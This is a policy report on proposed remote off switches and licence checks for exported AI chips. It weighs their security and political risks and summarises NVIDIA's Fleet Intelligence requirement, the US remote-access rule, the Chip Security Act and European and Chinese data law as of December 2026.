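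The comparison with Clipper is only partly right, because Clipper threatened confidentiality and an off switch threatens availability. Someone who misused Clipper's keys could have read private messages without the owner noticing, and nobody can make a message secret again once it has been read. A data centre's operators would notice a shutdown within seconds and could usually resume work once the chips restarted. But a shutdown can do serious harm while it lasts, and one key might stop thousands of machines at once.

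Like the Clipper chip, these controls would require customers to trust an outside authority to protect its keys and use them properly, and foreign customers have particular reason to doubt that it would.

NVIDIA's argument is strongest against a switch that is secret or acts instantly. In its post, NVIDIA objects to controls that work "without user knowledge and consent", but the owner of a chip under offline licensing would know about the licence and have weeks of warning before it expired. The objection about a single point of failure still applies to that scheme, because every chip would depend on one licensing authority. It also applies to NVIDIA, which already signs the firmware for all its GPUs.

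### Theft or misuse of a signing key

A chip that accepts signed messages can check which key signed them, but not who was using the key. In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government, exploited this weakness at Microsoft to break into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group had a Microsoft key that let it sign its own login tokens. The key was for consumer accounts, but a second flaw made it work on business and government accounts too.

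The US State Department discovered the intrusion through detailed logs it had paid extra for. Microsoft then investigated 46 possible explanations but, by the time of the review, still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable.

NVIDIA has lost keys too. In 2022, the criminal group Lapsus$ stole a terabyte of the company's data and published some of it after failing to agree on a ransom. The leak included two certificates that NVIDIA's developers used to sign drivers and other programs, according to TechRadar's *Stolen Nvidia code signing certificates used to sign off malware*. Criminals then used them to make malware look like NVIDIA software. Although the certificates had expired, Windows could still load malware signed with them, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*.

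The NVIDIA certificates were for software that runs on Windows, so the theft doesn't show that anyone could sign GPU firmware. But in both cases, an old key remained dangerous. Microsoft had planned to retire its stolen key in March 2021, more than two years before it discovered the misuse. Retiring a key could be even harder with Petrie's security blocks, because the public key is part of the chip's wiring.

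The damage from a theft would depend on what the key was for:

| Stolen key | What the thief could do |
|---|---|
| Key for licences | Keep smuggled chips running |
| Key for shutdown commands | Stop any chip that the command can reach |
| Key for firmware | Sign harmful firmware, which someone would still have to install |

A stolen licence key would undermine export controls, but it wouldn't let the thief stop a law-abiding owner's chips. This is a strong reason to prefer licences to shutdown commands. Using different keys for different batches, as Petrie suggests, would limit the damage further. If the authority divided a million chips equally among 100 keys, one stolen key would affect 10,000 chips. But the authority would have to store the keys separately, or one break-in could expose them all.

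### A flaw in the management system

The baseboard management controller (BMC) lets an administrator restart a server or switch it off remotely. On 25 June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in MegaRAC, a BMC software product from the company AMI. The flaw let an attacker get past the login remotely, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2024-54085*. US federal agencies had until 16 July to fix it or stop using the product.

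Eclypsium, the security company that found the flaw, says in *A Historic First* that an attacker could use it to take full control of a server, damage its hardware with excessive voltage, or make it keep restarting until someone physically intervened. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in stressing the danger. CISA confirmed that attackers were using the flaw but didn't report what damage they had done.

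Data centres already have a kind of remote off switch, and attackers have found a way to reach it, although they still have to get into each owner's management network. A central shutdown service would connect many owners' chips to one system, so a single break-in could affect them all.

A licence check could also make an ordinary BMC attack harder to recover from. Suppose an intruder restarts 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each. Today, the operator can use the GPUs again after regaining control of the servers. With Petrie's security blocks, all 8,000 would need new licences first.

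Offline licensing avoids the worst of these dangers because it doesn't need a channel for remote commands. An intruder could still delay or delete renewals, so owners would need spare licences and a well-protected management network.

### An accidental shutdown

Expiry checks sometimes stop machines by mistake. On 12 August 2008, customers who had installed a recent update from VMware, which makes software for running virtual machines, couldn't start their virtual machines. In *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008), VMware attributed the problem to a time limit it had accidentally left in the finished product.

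VMware planned to release a fix that evening. Until then, customers could set their servers' clocks back, but a Canadian government bulletin, republished as AusCERT's *VMware ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 patch causing error* (2008), warned that this could break databases and mail servers. VMware said in its FAQ that it couldn't quickly open a "licensing backdoor" because its code didn't contain one. An override would have helped customers that day, but it would also have been a target for anyone who wanted to avoid paying. An override for chip licences would create the same problem, and smugglers would benefit most.

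A larger failure hit the British mobile network O2 on 6 December 2018. A security certificate in software supplied by Ericsson expired at 4:30 a.m., which caused the software to fail. *O2 network outage* (2019), a decision by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, records that the disruption lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers. Engineers needed about 12 hours to find a fix.

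Ofcom decided that O2 had taken all appropriate steps to protect its network. O2 tested new software, but its tests weren't designed to find this kind of error, and nobody had told it about the built-in certificate. The owner of an AI chip could face the same problem if the manufacturer didn't fully explain how its licence check worked.

Known expiry dates are easier to prepare for. Suppose a chip has a 90-day licence and its owner renews it two weeks early. If the authority's servers then fail for ten days, the chip keeps running. The new licence could run for 90 days from the date of issue, so that renewing early would not give smugglers extra time. The owner would then renew about five times a year instead of four.

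Staggering licence expiry dates between clusters, with all the chips in a cluster sharing one date, could also limit the damage from a long failure. Staggering them chip by chip would be a mistake. If the 90-day licences of 1,024 GPUs expired evenly over the period, about 11 would expire every day, and losing 11 GPUs could stall a training run that uses all 1,024.

Neither measure would help if the licence-checking software misread valid licences. The manufacturer would need to try each new version on a small number of chips before releasing it to everyone.

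### Political and commercial pressure

A supplier can also cut off a customer deliberately. On 18 July 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner that is partly owned by Russia's Rosneft and has about 8% of India's refining capacity. Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara later that month. Nayara said this restricted its access to its own data and tools, and called the decision a "dangerous precedent for corporate overreach", according to S&P Global.

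Nayara asked the Delhi High Court to intervene, and Microsoft restored the services within days, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* reported that a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed the restoration. Nayara reduced production at its refinery during this period, but Hydrocarbon Processing attributed that to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

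The case involved an American supplier, European sanctions and an Indian customer, so a chip buyer might have to worry about the policies of countries other than the one where the chip was designed. Nayara also complained that Microsoft had acted on its own interpretation of the sanctions. A licensing authority or chip company that was unsure about the law might likewise find it safer to refuse to renew a licence.

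#### How foreign governments see the risk

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, warned in January 2026 that "dependencies can be weaponised against us", according to Eastern Eye's *Europe must end reliance on foreign tech, EU official says*. She also admitted that Europe can't design and manufacture very advanced chips. European buyers who disliked a licence check in American chips would therefore have few alternatives.

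In June 2026, the European Commission proposed measures to support European chips, cloud services and AI, including a plan to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. *European Union launches tech sovereignty initiative to boost chips, cloud and AI* (Associated Press, 2026) linked the proposals to fears of a "kill switch" in American technology services. It reported that these fears grew after the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor and Microsoft cancelled his email account. In October, *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) said that a brief shutoff of leading American AI models had increased Europe's desire for independence.

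These European worries are mainly about cloud and AI services, which a provider can already withdraw. According to *Get over your X*, a paper from the think tank ECFR, three American companies have a 70% share of Europe's cloud infrastructure. An off switch would extend this dependence to chips that European companies had bought and installed in their own buildings.

China's internet regulator treated even the possibility of remote shutdown as a security risk in the dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip, and the authorities discouraged purchases of the chip. The position of Gulf governments is less clear.

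A control that drives customers away could also defeat its own purpose. Ansari cites a game-theory study which found that overly strict export controls can speed up a rival country's own chip development. An off switch could have a similar effect by giving buyers another reason to support local suppliers.

Supporters can reply that without these controls there may be no sale at all. A government might approve an export only if it could later refuse to renew the chips' licences, and some buyers would probably prefer a chip with conditions to no chip. But the government could add new conditions after the customer had built its business around the hardware, when refusing them would be much more expensive.

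#### Commercial uses of the same control

A chip company could also use an off switch to increase its profits. It could demand a new fee to keep old chips running, or refuse to renew licences for customers who resold their chips. NVIDIA set a precedent when it limited Ethereum mining on some of its graphics cards and introduced a separate line of cards for miners. NVIDIA would also have a conflict of interest if it controlled the licences of cloud companies that compete with it.

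Large AI developers might benefit too. Ansari warns that centralised control of computing could let established companies influence the regulator and harm academic and open-source research. A university would find it harder than a large company to pay lawyers if a licence renewal was late.

### Safeguards and their limits

#### Splitting control among several parties

Petrie's rule that several organisations must sign each licence makes theft harder, but it can also make deliberate refusal easier. The table shows this for five signatories:

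| Signatures needed for a renewal | Keys a thief must steal | Refusals needed to block a renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

If all five parties must sign a shutdown command, any one of them can block it, whereas if all five must sign a renewal, any one of them can cause a shutdown by doing nothing.

Ansari writes that requiring approval from all or most of a set of governments could reduce any one party's control over an off switch. With expiring licences, requiring all of them to approve a renewal would increase that control, because any one government could block the renewal. Requiring approval from three of five governments is a better compromise, but three allied governments could still act together against a customer elsewhere.

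Nobody has built a prototype of such joint control for AI training. Ansari lists unanswered questions about who would choose the signatories and what should happen when one doesn't respond.

#### Public firmware and independent audits

Publishing the firmware would let outsiders look for mistakes and hidden functions. The guarantee processor's designers recommend building it from OpenTitan or Caliptra, which are open-source designs for a chip's root of trust. Owners would also need a way to confirm that their chips run the published code. They could compile it themselves and compare the result with the chip's attestation report, provided that compiling the same code always produced an identical file. This check wouldn't cover the GPU's other firmware or its circuits.

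Independent auditors could check things that owners can't see, such as how the authority stores its keys and whether it retires old ones on time. An auditor might have noticed that Microsoft's 2016 key was still in use after its planned retirement. But an audit describes a system at one moment, and an auditor can miss a secret theft. The authority could also publish every licence refusal and the reason for it, so customers could spot discrimination and challenge it in court.

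#### Owner consent

NVIDIA insists on user consent, which is a good safeguard for an owner such as a hospital that wants to disable its own stolen equipment. An export control can't rely on consent alone, because a smuggler would refuse.

Consent also means less when customers must give it to buy the product. An optional off switch could become compulsory, as Fleet Intelligence did for foreign neoclouds. A neocloud's tenants would lose their work in a shutdown, and they might never have agreed to the switch.

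#### Slow expiry

A licence that lasts for months gives an owner time to repair a fault, appeal against a refusal or move important work elsewhere. Nayara got its services back within days of going to court. Under a 90-day licence, a company in its position would probably have kept its chips running throughout the dispute.

The authority could make expiry even less disruptive by reducing performance in stages. For most users, cutting a chip to 1% of its performance, as in RAND's version, would be almost the same as switching it off. A first stage at 50% would warn the owner without stopping essential services, although large training runs would slow down badly.

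Licences that expire slowly are better suited to enforcing rules about the long-term use of chips than to emergencies in which a government wants to stop a dangerous AI system immediately. Each extra week before a licence expires also helps smugglers.

#### Exemptions for hospitals and other critical users

A hospital that owns its chips could receive licences that last for years. The authority would have to inspect those chips, because a chip with such a long licence would be especially valuable to a smuggler. It would also have to decide which users are critical and review that list when chips change owners.

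Exemptions are much harder to apply in rented data centres, where a hospital may use a GPU one day and a game studio the next. If the authority exempted every neocloud with a hospital customer, it would exempt a large part of the market. A neocloud could instead reserve some exempt machines for critical customers, but this would require spare capacity and regular checks that nobody else was using the machines.

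### Which risks are new?

Some of these dangers exist whether or not anyone builds an off switch, because NVIDIA can already sign new firmware and administrators can already switch off servers remotely.

| Failure | Risk that exists today | What a built-in control could add |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | A thief could sign harmful firmware, but someone would have to install it | A thief could stop connected chips with signed commands, without an installation |
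| Management flaw | An intruder can restart a server or switch it off | One break-in could affect many owners, and restarted chips might need new licences |
| Accident | A faulty update can stop the chips that receive it | Chips could stop even though nobody had changed anything |
| Coercion | A government could order a vendor to withhold support or sign a harmful update | A government could stop chips it had already let a customer buy, by blocking their renewal |

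Today, an owner can refuse a suspicious update and keep using the chip. If NVIDIA shut down, most of its chips would still work. Confidential computing is a partial exception, because it usually relies on NVIDIA's attestation service.

Expiring licences would make a chip depend on someone else's continued approval, so a lost key, a broken server or a political dispute could stop it without any attack. A location check that only sends reports doesn't create this dependence.

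## What do laws and sales terms require, and who receives the data?

In early December 2026, the broadest requirement to monitor AI chips came from NVIDIA rather than a government. The company had just made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some foreign customers. A US export rule that took effect in November requires suppliers to find out who uses the chips in foreign data centres, and a bill close to passing in Congress would require proof that exported chips haven't gone to a forbidden country. None of these measures requires an off switch.

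### NVIDIA's sales terms

On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that non-US neoclouds must use the software, which it said lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

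Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reported that nobody yet knew the start date, which chip generations were included, or what would happen to a neocloud that refused. The chip generation matters because the software's signed integrity check doesn't cover the H100 or older chips.

It is also unclear whether "non-US" refers to the company or the data centre. An American neocloud with a site in Malaysia might be exempt, although its chips are as far from US inspectors as a local company's. The requirement presumably doesn't apply to companies that buy chips for their own use either. That leaves a large gap because, as a researcher told Transformer, smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor that re-exports the chips from a third country.

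NVIDIA can stop selling to a customer, whatever the formal penalty. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that the company had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Being cut off would hurt a neocloud that needs new chips every year much more than a company that already has all the chips it wants.

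#### Does usage data reach the government?

NVIDIA has described the audits in terms of identity and location. But by default, the software also sends activity readings to NVIDIA's cloud.

BIS's access to those activity readings may depend on whether the customer or NVIDIA answers its questions. NVIDIA says customers verify their own chips. A neocloud could give BIS a signed inventory report, which needn't include activity readings. TechRadar, however, describes NVIDIA as verifying the chips during BIS inspections. If NVIDIA answered from its own database, which would hold the activity readings as well as the locations, BIS might ask for the readings too.

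A neocloud could reduce this risk by not exporting the activity readings, which the software already allows. The neocloud would still provide the identity and location data that NVIDIA mentions, but it is unclear whether NVIDIA would accept this as compliance.

It is also unclear what neoclouds must tell their tenants. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* covers the announcement without mentioning tenants or usage data. A tenant would have to ask the neocloud whether the agent is running and which readings it exports.

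Some suppliers see the software as a way to get exports approved. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American NVIDIA partner with a hub in Malaysia. He said in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) that his company would adopt the software if that helped customers get GPUs. He also complained that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced further compliance requirements.

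#### Huang's testimony on tracking

In his prepared testimony for the Senate hearing, Huang presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent diversion, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. He also admitted that smugglers had taken computers with NVIDIA chips into China. He blamed a complicated supply chain and said the problem lay with "our customers' customers' customer", The Korea Times reported.

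Sales terms are harder to enforce once a chip is resold. NVIDIA can impose conditions on a company that buys from it, but later owners of the chip may never have agreed to them. The first buyer could promise to pass the conditions on, but NVIDIA would need a way to find out if it broke that promise.

Tracking also depends on the buyer's cooperation. About a month before the Senate hearing, Huang said that NVIDIA had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware. At the hearing, he acknowledged the blocked inspections. The two statements may refer to different times or shipments, but a customer that can refuse an inspection can prevent a complete count. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said that NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The US Justice Department is still investigating.

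Members of Congress were sceptical of NVIDIA's past efforts. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compared its controls to those of a company that makes chips for video games, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

### The US rule on remote access

A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip may still be able to rent one in another country. BIS used to advise that selling computing power was outside its export rules because the provider sent no goods, software or technology to the user. It reversed that position in November, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

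The new rule is an "interim final rule", which means it applies while BIS collects comments. It was due to take effect on 19 November 2026, with comments open until 19 January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that BIS had already said it wouldn't enforce.

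#### Who needs a licence

Here a licence is permission from BIS to make a transaction, not a file that a chip checks. A supplier needs one if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country in the US government's "D:5" group, which includes China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these places.

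BIS measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP). For a chip like the H100, this is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. At 16 bits, that gives:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The rule applies above 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. If the company training on 1,024 H100s in the earlier example were Chinese, its provider would exceed that threshold, with about 16.2 million TPP.

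This threshold is low for AI work. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations set as a threshold in Executive Order 14110. WilmerHale notes that the AI Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice that much computing power without a licence if the order counted as low-volume.

Splitting the work between buildings doesn't necessarily avoid the limit, because BIS counts data centres together if they share computing resources or workloads. It also counts access through an intermediary.

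The rule also applies after the sale. If a foreign data centre starts renting too much computing power to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its approval. Data centres that were already providing such access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

NVIDIA has warned neoclouds to keep their Chinese clients to 49%, according to Tom's Hardware. It probably chose that figure because of an older rule, which covers a Chinese company that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The 49% limit isn't enough to satisfy the new rule, because a Chinese client with 49% of a data centre of 2,000 H100s would still have 980 of them, or about 15.5 million TPP.

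#### Records of customers, but not of workloads

The rule requires suppliers and data centres to collect information about customers. BIS expects a supplier to keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including whether any customers are directly or indirectly owned by companies or people in the restricted countries. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead.

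The National Law Review mentions no requirement to install monitoring software, record which programs a customer runs or measure how busy the chips are. A provider could comply with most of the rule using company registers, identity documents and its records of how many GPUs each customer rents.

Two parts of the rule depend on what the computing power is used for. A licence is also required if a permitted customer uses it to train or supply models for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A data centre doesn't need a licence if it provides the computing power only for a commercial recommender system that doesn't generate new content, such as one that suggests products in an online shop, and if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

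Telemetry wouldn't establish who owns a tenant or what it is building, so a provider would have to rely on contracts and the tenant's own statements, perhaps with an audit. Because the provider has to ask about ownership and may ask what the tenant is building, a tenant is more likely to notice this rule than NVIDIA's monitoring requirement.

Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because, BIS says, the risk of diversion is higher there. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. The report lists the companies involved and their parents, the destination, any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS could learn from it that a company in Malaysia had received 500 GPUs, but not whether anyone had switched them on.

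If BIS refuses a provider a licence under the rule, the provider has to cut the customer's access to below the threshold, which it can do by closing the account. Unlike a remote off switch, the rule gives BIS no technical control over a chip. BIS relies on the provider to carry out the order, and the provider can appeal or disobey.

#### An uncertain legal basis

A court might find that BIS went beyond its powers. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought controlling cloud access required a change in the law. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate, according to Tom's Hardware.

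NVIDIA is applying the rule worldwide and wants Congress to give the rule a firm legal basis. If a court struck it down before Congress acted, NVIDIA could keep the same restrictions in its contracts. Little might then change for a foreign neocloud, except that it would have to dispute the restrictions with NVIDIA instead of a government agency.

Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, could remove some of the doubt. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in foreign data centres.

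### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act began in May 2025 as a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. Transformer noted that the original bill didn't specify how manufacturers should track the chips. The bill has since become broader and, in some ways, easier to satisfy.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). In June, the bill's sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. His proposal (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026) shows how the system might work.

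#### What would count as proof

Under the June text, advanced AI chips sent abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The name suggests a feature of the chip, but the definition includes ordinary inspections:

| Accepted method | Who provides the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular audits or inventories on site | People who visit the approved location | Chips can move between visits |
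| Regular certification that all the chips are accounted for | A US-based company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the Commerce Department trusts | It depends on that organisation's honesty and control |
| Signal-delay check | A trusted landmark server and the chip | It sets only a maximum distance, and the chip's key must stay secret |

The definition also covers other software, firmware or hardware mechanisms, so Fleet Intelligence might qualify if its evidence were reliable enough for the Commerce Department.

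A US company that certified its own chips would have to show that it kept continuous, secure control of them, including during repairs and disposal. A large American cloud company with its own foreign data centres could probably do this. A foreign neocloud would be more likely to need inspections or tracking software. The Commerce Department could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

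#### What the government would learn

Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026) wrote in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* that the bill would require chipmakers to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users. The June text is less definite. It lets the Commerce Department require a report to BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted, after allowing reasonable time to check or repair it. Evidence of tampering could also trigger a report.

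This allowance for repairs matters because a failed check often has an innocent explanation. Suppose 100,000 chips each undergo one location check a day, and network faults cause 0.1% of the checks to fail. If owners had to report every failure immediately, BIS would receive 100 false alarms a day. Most of these would probably disappear if owners could repeat the test for a week before reporting.

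The Commerce Department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user. It could demand the information it needs from anyone involved in the chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security. The clause on these records doesn't mention utilisation, programs or data. It also doesn't specify whether the "end user" of a rented chip is the neocloud or the tenant. If it is the tenant, the government would need regularly updated rental records, because a GPU might have several tenants in one week.

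The text offers some protection for privacy. The rules would have to allow for foreign laws on privacy and local data storage, and the department would have to consult privacy experts. When it later considered stronger mechanisms, it would have to prioritize reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity. These clauses don't limit how long the records could be kept or what else the government could use them for.

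#### Off switches and stronger mechanisms

Under the June text, the section may not be read as directing the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing restricts a device to a certain area.) It also may not be read as directing the department to require new hardware for location checks or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States.

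This clause doesn't tell the department to require off switches, but it doesn't clearly forbid the department from requiring them. The text also orders a study of stronger mechanisms within two years, followed by annual updates for three more. The study would cover ways to prevent tampering and "unauthorized use", and the department could then make suitable mechanisms compulsory. An off switch is one way to prevent unauthorised use, so a future government that wanted one might argue that the clause left it free to require it. A chip company could reply that Congress had obviously meant to exclude off switches.

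The study would have to estimate each method's cost and effect on performance. It would also have to consider whether the method introduced new vulnerabilities and how much it would cost someone to defeat it on a large scale. Published designs for licence checks have mostly left these questions unanswered.

#### Where the bill stood in December

The House passed its version of the defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The two chambers then had to agree on a final text. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act, according to unnamed people cited by Eastland. They said the bill had changed very little in the final negotiations.

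The Chip Security Act was not yet law. Both chambers still had to pass the final defence package, and the president had to sign it. The act's chances were good, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. But nobody had published the final text, and it could differ from the June version. Eastland described it as requiring a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests chipmakers would still have a choice between the two.

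Even a signed law wouldn't take effect immediately. If the final text kept the June deadlines and the president signed it on 31 December 2026, the Commerce Department would have to send Congress a report on suitable mechanisms by late July 2027. Draft rules would be due by late September and final rules by the end of the year. The department could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and other export powers weren't enough to deal with the problem.

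An industry group that includes NVIDIA has objected that chip tracking is untested and may not be technically feasible. The objection is reasonable against a compulsory signal-delay check, since nobody has published results from a large fleet, but it is much weaker against the June text, which accepts audits and calls only for feasible techniques. NVIDIA has also undermined the objection by telling foreign neoclouds to use software that NVIDIA says can verify where chips are.

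### Representative Foster's plan for licence checks

Bill Foster, a House sponsor of the Chip Security Act, is planning a bill that would go further and include a licence check, ynet reported. This check would be a technical control, unlike the export licences in the remote-access rule.

Foster's plan would need rules that the Chip Security Act doesn't provide. Someone would have to issue the licences, decide when to refuse one, and hear appeals. The bill would also have to specify whether the check happens only at start-up or repeatedly during use. If it happened only at start-up, a stolen chip could keep running until someone restarted it.

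A licence check might need less information than the other measures. An authority could renew a licence knowing only the chip's identity and the owner's name, without any record of how the chip had been used. But to catch chips that someone had moved, the authority would probably depend on the tracking that the Chip Security Act is meant to establish.

The plan goes against the June text's clause on off switches, and all the security objections to a central authority that can stop chips would apply to it. In December 2026 it was still only a plan, so it placed no duty on anyone.

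### Limits under European and Chinese law

American rules for exported chips apply to machines in countries with their own data laws. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation covers information that relates to an identifiable person. Most GPU temperatures and serial numbers in a large data centre don't relate to one, but an IP address or a hostname might. A neocloud that sends personal data to NVIDIA needs a legal ground and normally has to inform the person. A demand from a US agency doesn't automatically justify sending personal data to the United States.

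The EU's Data Act, adopted in 2023, lets users of connected products obtain the data that those products generate. Its definition of a connected product excludes those whose main function is to store, process or transmit data for someone other than the user. This part of the law may therefore not cover a server that a neocloud rents out, but may cover one that a company runs for itself. The act also requires cloud providers to guard against foreign governments obtaining non-personal data held in the EU when this would break EU law or a member state's law. A European neocloud might have to consider this requirement before giving BIS a tenant's usage history.

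China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations in China to get official approval before they give data stored there to a foreign law-enforcement body. This could make a BIS audit of a Chinese data centre impossible without Beijing's consent. Chinese regulators also treat tracking as a security problem in itself, as the H20 dispute showed.

### The rules side by side

The table shows the position in early December 2026. The entries for the Chip Security Act follow the June text.

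| Rule | Status | Data demanded | Who receives it | Power to disable a chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence requirement | Company term, announced on 30 November 2026 with no known start date | Identity and location, though the default settings also send activity readings | NVIDIA's cloud and the neocloud, with identity and location records for BIS audits | None, but NVIDIA can refuse further sales |
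| US remote-access rule | Interim rule in force since November 2026 | Customers' ownership and headquarters, the amount of computing power they can use, and details of some sales | Data centres and suppliers, with sales reports and licence applications going to BIS | None, but a provider without a licence must limit a customer's access |
| Chip Security Act | Bill, reportedly in the final defence package but not law | Evidence that chips haven't been diverted, and possibly each chip's location and end user | Commerce Department | Not required, but not clearly forbidden |
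| Foster's licensing plan | Planned bill | A valid licence for the chip, with other details undecided | A licensing authority, not yet specified | Yes, a chip without a licence would not run |
| EU data laws | In force | No telemetry for governments, but some rights for users to obtain data and limits on sending it abroad | Users with a right to the data | None |
| China's Data Security Law | In force | No telemetry, but official approval before data goes to foreign law enforcement | Chinese authorities receive the request for approval | None |
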